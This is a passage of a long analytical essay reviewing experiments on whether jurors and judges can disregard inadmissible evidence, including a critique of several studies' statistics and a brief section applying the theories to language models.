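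Sklansky doubts that the story model makes instructions hopeless. Jurors already decide what their story has to account for, and they leave out last night's dreams and the courtroom furniture. They also rebuild their stories throughout a trial as new testimony comes in, so he sees no reason why they couldn't drop one item along the way. This is only partly convincing, because new testimony gives a juror grounds for thinking his old story was false, whereas a juror told to disregard a genuine confession has to rebuild his story while still believing the original. Sklansky's stronger argument is that the problem arises only if jurors have absorbed the evidence before the judge speaks, which makes a prompt instruction more promising than one at the end of the trial.

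### Why people might be unwilling

The other theories concern motives. Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, from the 1960s, holds that people value their freedom to choose and try to restore it when somebody takes it away. In one experiment that Wistrich and colleagues cite, people found a piece of music more attractive after the experimenters withdrew it from the selection. In another, people who had supported a position largely turned against it when told they had "no choice" but to agree. A judge who tells jurors what they may not consider could provoke the same response.

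Reactance predicts that a sterner order will work less well. Wolf and Montgomery's stakeout experiment fits that prediction, but Demaine's contradicts it. Reactance also does not easily explain the wiretap verdicts, because the judge restricted both instructed groups in the same way and only one of them kept using the recording.

A simpler motive than rebellion against the judge fits those verdicts better. Jurors may want to reach the right verdict, and may think that a man who has confessed to killing two people should not go free because the police made a procedural error. They would then use a clear recording because it helps them find the truth, and ignore an inaudible one because it doesn't. In a follow-up study, *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony*, Sommers and Kassin (2001) tested whether jurors comply selectively in this way, whether people who enjoy thinking hard do so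 more than others, and whether such people sometimes overcorrect. Engel and colleagues cite the study as evidence that instructions can produce overcorrection.

Still, the wiretap verdicts alone don't settle the dispute, because the story model can explain them too. Jurors who are told that nobody could make out the recording can form a new story in which the confession may never have happened, while those told that the police had no warrant still have a story that includes the confession. To separate the explanations, an experimenter needs to identify people who want to ignore the information and see whether they succeed.

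### Asking people what they want

Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) took this approach in *Intentionally "Biased"*. They suspected that psychologists had misread a large body of research by assuming that all the participants were trying to ignore the information. Much of that research concerns hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In a classic 1975 study by Baruch Fischhoff, people who had learned the correct answer to a question overestimated how many others, who didn't know it, would choose that answer. The usual interpretation was that they couldn't imagine not knowing.

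Dietvorst and Simonsohn gave people a version of Fischhoff's task, with a question about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal. They asked whether knowing the right answer would make a person better or worse at predicting what other people would say. According to Chicago Booth Review's *You Can’t Ignore What You Already Know* (2019), 73% thought it would help. In a second study, most participants also thought that knowing more about a company's earnings would help people predict the forecasts of those who know less. Psychologists call the usual error in that task the curse of knowledge.

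Using a known answer to predict what other people will choose is not a mistake in itself, though people may still give it too much weight. If a question has four possible answers and you have no idea which is right, your best guess is that a quarter of other people will choose each. Once you learn that the third answer is correct, you should expect more than a quarter to choose it, provided that people do better than chance. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) makes a similar argument. An outcome is evidence about what you should have estimated, and your own estimate is evidence about what others would estimate.

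The third study is the most important for the dispute. Dietvorst and Simonsohn first asked participants whether they would use the correct answer, if given it, to predict another person's response. They then told the answer to some participants, chosen at random. Learning the answer raised the estimates of people who had said they would use it, but produced no hindsight bias in people who had said they would not.

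This is good evidence that intention matters, and the random assignment means that the bias in the first group came from learning the answer. But the experiment didn't randomly assign people to be willing or unwilling to use the answer, so those who said they would not use it may have been more careful to begin with, or better at imagining that they didn't know it. If they were a minority, as the first two studies suggest, the experiment also had less chance of detecting a small bias among them. And the answer to a quiz question is easy to ignore, whereas evidence at a trial can change how a juror interprets other facts, such as a quarrel, an alibi or a marriage.

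The fourth study returned to the murder trial, with 571 participants. According to their blog post on the work, *Intentionally Biased* (2019), Dietvorst and Simonsohn replicated Kassin and Sommers's finding, in a field with few replications. Many more people voted guilty when the judge excluded the phone call for lack of a warrant than when he excluded it as unreliable. Participants' desire to use the call statistically accounted for the difference. When the judge explained what would follow if courts allowed searches without warrants, guilty votes fell, and they fell further when the explanation was more detailed.

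So jurors will give a genuine confession less weight if someone persuades them that the rule is worth having. The paper's abstract claims only that persuasion "reduced the impact" of the evidence. The fall in guilty votes could also reflect a general reluctance to convict, since a talk about the dangers of warrantless searches may turn jurors against the police. Researchers could check this by giving the same talk to jurors who never heard about the call and seeing whether they convict less too.

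In the wiretap case that Engel and colleagues used, mentioning the defendant's rights worked no better than the plain instruction. Perhaps saying that somebody broke a rule is less persuasive than explaining what the rule prevents. The difference between the two experiments suggests that a single sentence of explanation may not help much, even though Steblay and colleagues found that giving reasons helped on average.

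### When the explanation backfires

Kerri Pickel's *Inducing Jurors to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (1995) is the usual counterexample. College students acting as mock jurors listened to a recording of a theft trial. Some heard hearsay against the defendant, and others heard that he had a previous conviction. The judge either admitted the evidence, excluded it without explanation, or excluded it and explained the legal basis. According to Sklansky's summary, jurors disregarded the hearsay whether or not the judge explained the ruling, but they disregarded the previous conviction only when the judge gave no explanation.

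Pickel's results show that an explanation can make an instruction less effective, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that jurors are unwilling to ignore evidence than they first appear. Her further experiment suggested that people judged the fairness of using the two kinds of evidence differently. If jurors think it is fair to use a defendant's record, a legal explanation may only show them that they disagree with the law. They may have followed an unexplained ruling because it gave them no reasoning to dispute. On this reading, Pickel's judge explained the rule without persuading anyone that it was right, while Dietvorst and Simonsohn's judge persuaded some jurors.

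Another common objection comes from hindsight studies, where paying people to be accurate does not reliably cure the bias. Engel and colleagues cite work from 1977 and 1991 for this. The objection assumes that if people could ignore the outcome when they wanted to, money would make them want to. But most of Dietvorst and Simonsohn's participants believed that the forbidden information made them more accurate, and paying such people for accuracy gives them more reason to use it. An incentive is a fair test only if participants understand that they earn the money by ignoring the information.

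The same difficulty affects research on legal judgments. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those who knew that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to take precautions. A third group also knew about the flood, but went through a procedure meant to reduce hindsight bias, which made no significant difference. This result counts against the procedure, but it doesn't show whether people tried and failed to ignore the outcome or thought, not unreasonably, that a flood was some evidence of a flood risk.

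Jonathan Casper of Northwestern University studied lawsuits against the police over illegal searches. A search's legality doesn't depend on what the police find, yet jurors awarded punitive damages 52% of the time when the search had turned up wrongdoing and more than 65% when it had turned up nothing or they didn't know the outcome. The Los Angeles Times, in *The Nation* (1988), reported this as proof that jurors usually can't follow instructions to ignore evidence "even if they try". The figures can't show that, because many people would be able to award money to a criminal but wouldn't want to.

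### People who had no reason to use the information

The claim that people can ignore what they wish to ignore is harder to defend when the information is plainly worthless, because nobody has a motive to use it. Wistrich and colleagues describe two experiments that used such information.

In the first, Lee Ross and colleagues (1975) asked students to sort ten suicide notes into real and fake. They told some students that they had got nine right and others that they had got fewer than half right. They later admitted that every note was fake, so the scores meant nothing. Students who had received the high score still expected to do better on a genuine version of the task. One had decided that she was good at it because she liked the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who killed herself. She could disregard the score and still keep the conclusion about herself that she had drawn from it. Psychologists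 call this belief perseverance, and it is roughly what the story model would predict.

In the second, Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt (1994) had an accomplice tell some participants something unpleasant about a teaching assistant. Everyone then rated how nice the teaching assistant was on a scale from one to ten. The average rating was 9.33 among people who had heard nothing and 6.58 among those who had heard the gossip. When the accomplice added that she probably shouldn't have mentioned it, the rating was 6.71, so 95% of the gossip's effect remained. When the accomplice said instead that she had been thinking of a different person, the rating was 8.09, and 45% of the effect remained.

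As in the wiretap verdicts, people discounted false information much more than true information they weren't supposed to have. But here false information kept nearly half of its influence. Some participants may have suspected that the accomplice was covering up an indiscretion, which would give them a reason to keep believing her. It's harder to find such a reason in the suicide-note experiment. And Kassin and Sommers's estimate of 0 for the inaudible recording is too imprecise to rule out a true figure of 0.45.

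People can also fail because they lose track of what they are supposed to leave out. In *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias*, Marks and Arkes (2010) ran eight experiments and concluded that success in disregarding information depends on source confusion, or mixing up where one learned something. If a juror remembers that the defendant owed money but not whether this came from an admissible witness or from a document the judge excluded, trying to disregard the document won't help him.

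They also won't help if he can't tell that the evidence has affected him. In *Coerced Confessions and the Jury*, Kassin and Sukel (1997) gave 85 psychology students transcripts of a murder trial. In most versions the defendant had confessed, under heavy or light pressure from his interrogators, and the judge either admitted the confession or excluded it. The confession raised the conviction rate even when the judge excluded it, and even when jurors said it hadn't influenced them. Some of those jurors may have given the answer they thought they should give, but any who were sincere were wrong to believe they had ignored the confession.

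Upsetting evidence may also be harder to ignore, and Sklansky concedes that instructions may not fully offset an emotional reaction. But the experiments he lists don't support a simple rule. In one, by Rind and colleagues (1995), jurors followed an instruction to disregard a wiretap only when the charge was serious. If shock made instructions fail, one might expect the opposite. Perhaps jurors take the rules more seriously when breaking them could do the defendant more harm.

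Dietvorst and Simonsohn are probably right that much of jurors' apparent inability to ignore evidence is really unwillingness, and that a judge can change some of it by argument. This seems most likely when the evidence affects the verdict directly, as a clear confession does, because the juror knows what he is relying on and can decide to stop. Their experiments give much weaker support for this when the evidence affects the verdict by changing the juror's other beliefs, because he may want to remove its influence but not know which beliefs it has changed.

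### What the theories predict for a language model

The unwillingness theories could also apply to language models. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to give correct answers, and these aims conflict when a user forbids information that would improve the answer. If that conflict causes failures, a model should disregard a worthless passage more easily than a useful one, and a good explanation of the rule should help. A model has no obvious pride for an order to injure, but it might have picked up reactance from human writing, in which case sterner wording would produce worse results. In some tests for bias, models have arrived at an unbiased answer and then overridden it, which looks closer to unwillingness than to inability.

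If the inability theories are right, some influence will remain whatever reason the user gives, because the forbidden passage is still in the context. Most current models process text in order, so the passage can affect how they process a later document, much as Asch's listeners heard "impulsive" differently after "envious". An instruction at the end cannot change how the model processed the earlier text, although it can affect what the model does with the results. This would favour putting the instruction first. An instruction that repeats the forbidden fact also adds another mention of it to the context, which is a crude counterpart of the white bear. The passage might also shift the model's answer without appearing in its visible reasoning, as the verdicts shifted in Kassin and Sukel's experiment.

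Kassin and Sommers's design can be used to test AI models almost unchanged. An experimenter can give a model the same passage and the same instruction to disregard it, and vary only whether the passage is described as unreliable or as accurate but off limits. If the passage still influences the model's answers much more when it is described as accurate, the model's failure to disregard it depends at least partly on how useful the information is. If the influence is similar in both cases and well above zero, giving the model better reasons is unlikely to help much, and deleting the passage is safer.

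## Experiments on 265 judges

If jurors use forbidden evidence mainly because nobody has persuaded them to respect the rule against it, judges should do much better. They have studied the rules of evidence and apply them for a living, and most presumably think the rules are worth having. They also get a lot of practice at disregarding evidence, since a judge who keeps a confession from a jury has usually read it. If judges also fail to disregard what they have ruled out, training and respect for the law are not enough.

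Courts assume that judges disregard inadmissible evidence. In *Harris v. Rivera* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that judges sitting without a jury "routinely hear inadmissible evidence that they are presumed to ignore". Some legal systems rely on this assumption more heavily than the American one does. Engel and colleagues point out that in Germany, where professional judges decide cases alone or alongside lay judges, prosecutors routinely read out the defendant's criminal record.

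There are also reasons to expect judges to do worse than jurors. Wistrich and colleagues note that judges see far more inadmissible material, because much of it comes up before the trial or while the jury is out of the room. Judges may be too confident that they can ignore it. Most trial judges also decide alone, without the deliberation that seems, in some experiments, to help jurors follow instructions.

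Before 2005, only one experiment had tested judges. Landsman and Rakos (1994), in *A preliminary inquiry into the effect of potentially biasing information*, gave judges and ordinary adults the same civil case. Some learned that the defendant had taken safety measures after the accident. The law generally excludes such evidence as proof of fault, so that people can fix a hazard without seeming to admit blame. Another judge had already ruled it inadmissible, but it still influenced the judges about as much as it influenced the ordinary adults. Wistrich and colleagues thought the design might have exaggerated the effect, because judges normally make such rulings themselves and may resent having someone else's imposed on them.

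### Seven cases and a questionnaire

Andrew Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, and the law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski recruited 265 sitting judges at five judicial education conferences. About two thirds were state judges, from Maricopa County in Arizona and from a large city whose judges took part on condition that it not be named. The rest were federal judges. The judges' average time on the bench ranged from about 7 to 14 years, depending on the conference.

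The researchers handed out questionnaires just before giving a talk on the psychology of judging. Each judge read several short cases and decided them as if sitting without a jury. Seven of the cases tested whether judges could ignore forbidden information, though no judge received all seven. For each case, some judges read a version without the information and others read one with it. In most of these cases, the judges who saw the information had to rule on whether the law allowed them to use it before deciding the case.

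### A demand for damages

In one case, a delivery truck hit a 31-year-old schoolteacher, who lost his right arm. The company admitted fault, and the judge only had to decide how much to award for pain and the loss of the arm. The judge had also presided over failed settlement talks. Some judges learned that the teacher's lawyer had offered to settle for $175,000, and others that he would accept no less than $10 million. The researchers reminded all of them that settlement talks are not admissible evidence.

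When people estimate an uncertain number, they tend to start from any number they have just seen and adjust too little. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it can happen even when the number is absurd. In one study that Wistrich and colleagues cite, people gave higher estimates of San Francisco's average daytime temperature after someone asked them whether it was above 558°F. Researchers have also looked for anchoring in language models.

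The judges' awards moved towards the number they had heard. The researchers tested the two demands on different judges, so each demand has its own comparison group.

| What the judges heard | Judges | Mean award | Median award | A quarter awarded at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 47 | $1,396,000 | $600,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Demand for $175,000 | 53 | $612,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| No figure | 37 | $808,000 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
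| Demand for $10 million | 38 | $2,210,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |

The typical award changed less than the mean. The low demand cut the mean award by 56% but cut the median, the award in the middle of the group, by only 17%. The high demand nearly tripled the mean and raised the median by 43%. Awards for pain have no natural ceiling, so a few very generous judges can dominate the mean and make it unstable. For example, the two groups that heard no figure read almost identical cases, yet their means differed by nearly $600,000, and their medians differed by $100,000 in the opposite direction.

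The demands shifted low, middling and high awards in the expected direction, though the shift was much larger among the high awards. The differences were statistically significant even on a test that uses only the ranking of the awards, so the effect was not limited to a few extreme awards.

Wistrich and colleagues consider this their best evidence that judges are unable, rather than unwilling, to ignore what they know. They write that it "strains credulity" to think that judges could have ignored the demands but chose, in pursuit of justice, to award less after one and more after the other. This argument is good but not conclusive. As they concede, the demand is arguably relevant, because the lawyer presumably based it on what his client had suffered. A judge who thought that $175,000 would satisfy the teacher might well see no reason to award him a million. That judge would be breaking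 the rule for an understandable reason, which would also explain higher awards after the higher demand.

### Evidence the judges excluded themselves

Another hypothetical case concerned Jones, who had helped make a successful film. He claimed that the studio's president had promised him a producer credit over breakfast, and a waitress thought she had overheard the promise. The president had since suffered a severe stroke and could not testify. In some judges' version of the case, they also listened to a tape of Jones telling a lawyer that he "got nervous and did not ask for it".

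The studio wanted to use the tape, and Jones objected that the law protects what clients tell their lawyers. The judge had to hear the tape to rule on the objection. Among the 45 judges who knew nothing about the tape, 55.6% found for Jones, compared with 29.2% of the 24 who heard it and ruled that it was privileged. A few judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case, and one added and ticked a box labelled "recuse self". Withdrawing serves a similar purpose to the screens that law firms put around privileged material.

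The tape's effect was large, but so were the ordinary differences between judges. Excluding the judges who admitted the tape, 64.5% of the federal magistrate judges found for Jones, compared with 31.6% of the judges from Maricopa County. The group his judge came from affected Jones's chances at least as much as whether the judge had heard him admit that his claim was false. This gives some support to Sklansky's suggestion that we compare the harm from failed instructions with the errors trials contain anyway, though the differences between judges hardly excuse the unfairness caused by the tape.

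The next case was a rape trial. A student said that a man named Geiger had forced himself on her in his room at a fraternity party. Geiger said she had consented. She had gone to the police within two hours and had bruises on her thighs. Some judges also read that her friends would testify that she often had casual, rough sex after drinking. Arizona law forbids such testimony. Of the 55 judges who did not read about the testimony, 49.1% convicted Geiger. Of the 35 who read about it and excluded it, 20.0% convicted him.

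Among judges who did not know about the testimony, 11 of 17 women (65%) and 14 of 35 men (40%) convicted. Among those who had read it and excluded it, 20% of the women and 20% of the men convicted. These groups are too small to show that the testimony affected women more. The testimony was unusually powerful because it described almost exactly the kind of encounter that Geiger claimed had taken place. Testimony about a more ordinary sexual history might have had less effect.

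Much older misconduct had a weaker influence. A mechanic had lost the use of an arm when a defective lawnmower (a snowblower for the judges in Minneapolis) tipped over on him. Some judges learned that he had once gone to prison for swindling retired people out of their savings, and that his latest conviction was fourteen years old. Those who excluded the convictions awarded a median of $400,000, compared with $500,000 among those who never heard of them. The difference was only marginally significant, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about 7.5% of the time.

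### Eight more months in prison

The smallest experiment, on federal district judges, shows how forbidden information can influence a judge who has openly refused to act on it. A man called Kaiser was awaiting sentence for possessing 150 grams of methamphetamine. The federal sentencing guidelines, then binding, set a range of 78 to 97 months. Kaiser had agreed to help prosecutors, who promised not to use anything he told them against him.

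Thirteen judges learned only that Kaiser had named his supplier. Twelve of them gave him 78 months, and the researchers dropped the thirteenth, who had gone below the range. Another fifteen judges learned that he had helped his cousin make the drug in a basement, and that the cousin's 15-year-old girlfriend often tried it out for them. The prosecutors broke their promise and asked for a longer sentence because he had endangered a child. Thirteen of the fifteen refused, but only six of those thirteen gave Kaiser the minimum. The thirteen judges' average sentence was 85.9 months, so what he had told the prosecutors in confidence added about eight months to his sentence.

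The guidelines also allow a rough estimate of the effect the information would have had if the judges had been free to use it. With the extra penalty, the range would have started at 151 months, 73 more than the minimum Kaiser otherwise faced. On that assumption, the remaining effect is 7.9/73, or about 0.1. The effect probably wasn't this small only because of the judges' self-control. Once they refused the request, the guidelines stopped them from going above 97 months, whether or not they could ignore what they had heard.

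### The missing group

There is no good way to calculate the remaining effect for the other cases, because Wistrich and colleagues did not randomly assign any judges to see the information and be free to use it. They could have done this in the film case by telling some judges that Jones had given up his privilege.

The judges who ruled that the evidence was admissible are an imperfect substitute because they chose their own group, and someone who admits a woman's sexual history probably finds it more persuasive than someone who excludes it. Using them would give a remaining effect of about 0.9 in the film case, where twelve judges admitted the evidence and 25% of them found for Jones, and 0.7 in the rape case, where thirteen judges admitted the testimony and one of them convicted. Wistrich and colleagues found no significant difference between the judges who admitted the testimony and those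 who excluded it, and concluded that it affected judges whether or not they thought it was admissible. With only thirteen judges in one of the groups, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

The same self-selection complicates even the comparison with judges who never heard the tape. A third of the judges who heard Jones's tape admitted it. Suppose that 15 of the 45 judges who never heard it would also have admitted it, and that all 15 were among the 25 who found for Jones. Only 10 of the other 30, or 33%, would then have found for him, which is close to the 29.2% among judges who heard the tape and excluded it. Under this extreme assumption, the tape hardly affected the judges who excluded it. If instead none of those 15 found for Jones, then 25 of the other 30, or 83%, did, and the tape's effect on the judges who excluded it was about twice as large as it appears.

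The second possibility is probably closer to the truth. A judge who sympathises with Jones is more likely to protect his tape, so the judges who excluded it probably already favoured him more than average. Likewise, judges inclined to believe Geiger's accuser were probably more willing to exclude the testimony about her. If so, the figures in both cases understate the influence of the excluded evidence. The settlement case doesn't have this problem because the judges made no ruling, so the researchers could compare everyone who heard a demand with everyone who didn't.

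### Two cases in which judges succeeded

The strongest piece of forbidden evidence in the study, a confession, had almost no effect. In the case, a masked man robbed a shop of $200 and drove off in a white Ford. The police found a similar car nearby with a number plate close to the one the cashier remembered, and she said its owner sounded like the robber. Some judges also learned that the owner had confessed after the police twice ignored his request for a lawyer. In his confession he described where the robber threw away the mask and gun, a detail the police had not told him.

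All but one of the 54 judges who read about the confession excluded it, so self-selection is not a problem here. Of the 53 who excluded it, 20.7% convicted, compared with 17.7% of the 51 who knew nothing about it. This difference of three percentage points has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate influence from the confession. The researchers calculated that it had only about a one in four chance of detecting a true difference of ten points.

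The result is still impressive. This experiment also lacked a group that was free to use the confession, but that group's verdicts are easier to guess here because the confession was accurate and detailed. If 90% of such judges would have convicted, the remaining effect is about 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.2. In the experiments by Engel and colleagues and by Kassin and Sommers, the recording still had at least half its influence on mock jurors who heard about illegal wiretaps, though they were judging different cases.

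Judges also managed to ignore what a search had found. A police officer outside a rock concert thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine near a parked car. Some judges decided whether to grant him a warrant to search the boot. Others learned that he had searched it without one and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that evening, and they decided whether the evidence was admissible. Both groups faced the same legal question of whether what the officer knew beforehand gave him "probable cause" to search. In the first group 23.9% thought it did, compared with 27.7% in the second.

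Each group had fewer than fifty judges, and some of them chose between badly worded answers, so the result needed repeating. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, ran three experiments with 900 state and federal judges and again found similar rulings whether or not the judges knew the outcome. But knowing the outcome seemed to distort their estimates of what the search was likely to find. The discovery stayed in the judges' minds without influencing their rulings, which strongly supports Sklansky's distinction between forgetting a fact and leaving it out of a decision.

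### Why the confession and the search were different

Both cases involved constitutional rights, which judges may take especially seriously. Wistrich and colleagues doubt that this is the explanation, since they see no reason for judges to care less about the confidentiality of legal advice than about a suspect's right to a lawyer. They tentatively suggest that judges are more careful when a higher court is likely to check their work. A defendant can appeal against a conviction or a ruling on a search. But appeals courts rarely change an award for pain and suffering, and prosecutors cannot appeal against an acquittal like Geiger's.

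This suggestion fits the results, but it undermines the researchers' main conclusion, that judges are influenced unwittingly and mostly can't help it. If the prospect of an appeal makes judges ignore a detailed confession, they can disregard evidence when they have a reason to, and at least some of their failures elsewhere come from not trying hard enough. Nobody could appeal against an anonymous questionnaire, so the explanation also works only if judges carried over a habit from their real work.

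The judges succeeded in only two of seven cases, so many explanations would fit. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that the judges in the robbery case might have compensated for what they knew by demanding stronger proof than usual. The wording of the question can't explain why judges succeeded in the robbery case and failed in the rape case, because the researchers asked for a verdict "based solely on the evidence admitted at trial" in both. The direction of the evidence may be a better explanation. The judges disregarded the confession, which pointed to guilt, but not the woman's sexual history, which pointed to innocence, much like the mock jurors in the experiment by Thompson and colleagues. Kaiser's longer sentence doesn't fit that pattern, though his guilt was no longer in question.

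The most convincing explanation for the search result is that judges follow rules of thumb. Some may routinely refuse to approve a search when the only real ground is an officer's claim to have smelled drugs. A judge who does this doesn't need to estimate how likely the search was to succeed, so knowing that it succeeded wouldn't affect the ruling. This theory would predict the later finding that judges' estimates changed while their rulings did not. It would also explain why the settlement demands had so much influence, since there is no rule for the value of an arm. It explains the robbery result less well, because judges there still had to weigh the remaining evidence.

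The researchers found no significant evidence, in any of the cases they checked, that judges with more years on the bench were better at resisting the information. The groups were small for this comparison, and even the newer judges were trained lawyers, so we can infer little from this result about whether legal training helps.

### From questionnaires to courtrooms

Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only fairly realistic experiments, especially those with real judges, are likely to show how judges behave in court. They add that laypeople mostly behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks, so the close match that Landsman and Rakos found between judges and other adults may not extend to other kinds of evidence. Wistrich and colleagues tested real judges but no laypeople, so their study can't show whether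 judges are better than jurors at the same task.

The cases in the experiments were also only a page or two long. In a real trial, a judge would hear far more evidence, which might weaken the influence of a single forbidden item. He would also have more reason both to follow the law and to want a just result, and these aims could conflict. A judge may find it harder to acquit a real defendant he knows is guilty than an imaginary robber, although judges do something similar whenever they exclude the evidence that a prosecution depends on.

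Wistrich and colleagues recommend that courts avoid the problem by dividing each case between two judges. One would handle settlement talks and disputes over documents, and the other would decide the case without having seen any of that material. Having two judges learn each case is expensive, though some courts already do this. The researchers also argue that their results strengthen the case for juries, despite jurors' own weaknesses. A judge can send the jury out of the room before listening to a disputed tape, but in a trial without a jury, the judge who decides the case has to hear it.

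## Ways of making the instruction work better

Dividing a case between two judges, or sending the jury out of the room, only helps if somebody anticipates the problem. When a witness blurts out something inadmissible in front of the jury, the judge can usually only tell jurors to disregard it, so psychologists have tried to write better instructions. An unusually systematic attempt is *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, published in December 2024 by Pamela Sandberg, Tess Neal and Karey O'Hara. It tested four additions to the standard order to disregard evidence, first in every possible combination and then all together.

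### Where the four additions came from

One addition to the instruction, from *Can the Jury Disregard That Information?* (Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson, 1997), is to make jurors suspicious of whoever brought up the evidence. In the first of the paper's two studies, mock jurors saw incriminating press coverage, and some also read an article in which the defence lawyer questioned the newspapers' motives for printing it.

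The second study concerned hearsay at the trial itself. The defence lawyer complained that the prosecutor had "deliberately asked a question" knowing that the answer would be inadmissible. The judge then told jurors that such evidence is sometimes introduced "in a deliberate attempt to manipulate the jury's thinking" (both quoted in Hougham, 2011, *Judicial Instructions and the Juror's Ability to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*). In both studies, the suspicious jurors reached verdicts similar to those of jurors who had never seen or heard the information.

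Of the jurors who heard the hearsay in the second study, the suspicious ones also thought it less likely to be true. They could probably ignore it because they no longer believed it, like the students in Kassin and Sommers's study who were told that the recording was inaudible. We can't tell from the second study whether suspicion would help jurors set aside something they still think is true.

The second addition, which also comes from Kassin and Sommers's wiretap experiment, is a "substantive" reason for ignoring the evidence, meaning one about its value as proof.

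The other two additions come from research on selling and were new to jury research. Car dealers sometimes offer a low price, wait for the customer to decide to buy, and then raise the price. Many customers go ahead anyway, apparently because they want to be consistent with their earlier decision. Sandberg and colleagues therefore asked jurors to commit at the start to disregarding any inadmissible evidence that came up. Having a language model restate a restriction before it answers is a similar idea. Other researchers had found that customers who are asked for advice on improving a brand feel closer to the company and become more likely to buy from it. So for the fourth addition, Sandberg and colleagues asked jurors for advice on helping future jurors disregard evidence.

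### Sixteen versions of one trial

In the first study, 322 American adults eligible for jury service read about a man charged with second-degree murder after a shooting in a bar fight. He claimed self-defence, no witness could confirm it, and the physical evidence fitted either account. All the participants learned that he had an old conviction and read the judge's instruction to disregard it. Each of the four additions was present or absent, which made sixteen versions of the trial, and about twenty people read each version.

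The defence lawyer tried to arouse suspicion in his closing argument by asking why the prosecution would mention such an old conviction and suggesting that it did so because its case was so weak. The judge gave the substantive reason, explaining that the rules of evidence treat old convictions as less relevant than recent ones.

No addition had a significant effect by itself. Suspicion seemed to raise acquittals slightly and the substantive reason seemed to lower them by about as much, but both differences could easily be chance. The only significant result in fifteen tests was the interaction of all four additions (b = 0.25, p = 0.03). Sandberg and colleagues took this to mean that the additions work when jurors receive all four. They report that 48% of participants voted not guilty with none of the additions and 60% with all four.

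The interaction doesn't support that conclusion. The statistical model scores each addition as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the four-way term is the product of the four scores. The product is +1 for jurors who received none, two or four additions, and −1 for jurors who received one or three. A positive coefficient therefore means jurors acquitted more often after an even number of additions than after an odd number, which no theory of jury behaviour predicts. Since none and four are both even, the interaction raises acquittals equally in those two groups and can't explain any difference between them.

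The 48% also seems to be a mistake, since it matches the model's average across all sixteen groups. Adding up the published coefficients gives about 54% for the group with no additions, so the full set gained roughly six percentage points, or about one person in twenty. By the same calculation, the group that got every addition except the substantive reason did better than the full set, at about 65%. The paper lists 62% for that group, which is still higher than the full set's 60%.

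Chance is a reasonable explanation for the interaction. Even if none of the additions had any effect, fifteen independent tests would produce at least one result with p below 0.05 about 54% of the time. Sandberg and colleagues did not correct for this, reasoning that the tests were independent. They kept all four additions partly because extra ones had no downside. That is a fair practical argument, but it means the first study gave them little reason to expect the full set to work.

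### The full set against the standard instruction

The second study used the same murder case with 624 new participants, randomly divided into four groups. These include every group needed to calculate the remaining effect.

| What participants read | People | Guilty verdicts | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No old conviction | 161 | 43.5% | |
| Conviction, no objection | 152 | 44.7% | 1 |
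| Conviction, standard instruction | 155 | 46.5% | 2.4 |
| Conviction, instruction with all four additions | 156 | 37.2% | −5.0 |

The old conviction made no detectable difference to the verdicts, just as the criminal record made none in the experiments by Engel and colleagues. With no instruction, hearing about the conviction had an effect of 1.3 percentage points before rounding, with a margin of error of 11 points either way. This effect is too small and uncertain to be a useful denominator, so it is close to meaningless to say that the standard instruction more than doubled the conviction's influence or that the full set overcorrected for it five times over.

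So we can't say the full set restored the verdict of people who never heard the evidence, because there was no measurable change to reverse. Convictions with the full set were about six points below the blinded baseline, but that difference also has a margin of error of 11 points, so it may be chance.

Sandberg and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, between the full set and the standard instruction. The nine-point gap is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. On the usual two-tailed test, p is 0.098. The one-tailed test is defensible because they registered their prediction before collecting data, but there were no significant differences among the four groups in an overall test. They also write that jurors given the standard instruction were 1.47 times more likely to convict, but that figure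 is the odds ratio, and the conviction rate was only 1.25 times as high.

A study would need about 440 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a nine-point difference, almost three times as many as this one had. It would also need to check that participants were paying attention. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on the second study, and the only attention check was a minimum time on each page. One participant reported having a reasonable doubt but considered the defendant guilty because the victim had been killed.

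### Disregarding the evidence or distrusting the prosecutor

Even if the full set reduces convictions, it may not do so by helping jurors disregard evidence. The lawyer's remark that the state's case was weak is an argument for acquittal, and it might persuade someone who had never heard of the old conviction. Researchers could test this by adding a similar remark to the trial that the never-exposed group reads.

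Hougham's dissertation gives some grounds for concern. She recruited people who had just been dismissed from jury duty at a Staten Island court, and used answers from 241 of them. They read about a murder trial in which a hair found under the victim's fingernail matched the defendant's. Before the trial, the judge gave some of them a general warning that they might have to ignore evidence. Others received a version designed to make them suspicious of lawyers' reasons for introducing such evidence, and the rest received no warning.

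The guilty rate was 37% with no warning, 29% with the general one and 26% with the suspicious one, but these differences could be due to chance. The suspicious warning significantly lowered participants' estimates of how likely the defendant was to have committed the murder, from 59% to 47%. It also made them think less of the prosecutor and of the other evidence in the case. It did not change their opinion of the forensic expert, even though the judge excluded his testimony about the hair in some versions of the trial. Hougham suggests that the warning may have drawn their attention to the prosecutor and away from the expert. That would help the defendant without getting jurors to disregard a particular piece of evidence.

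New Jersey introduced an instruction about the weaknesses of eyewitness memory, which substantially reduced jurors' reliance on weak identifications. But *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* reports that the instruction made jurors warier of eyewitnesses in general, and no better at telling good identifications from bad ones.

A better test would use a trial in which the forbidden evidence favours the defence. If the four additions help jurors disregard evidence, they should increase convictions in that trial.

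### What a court could use

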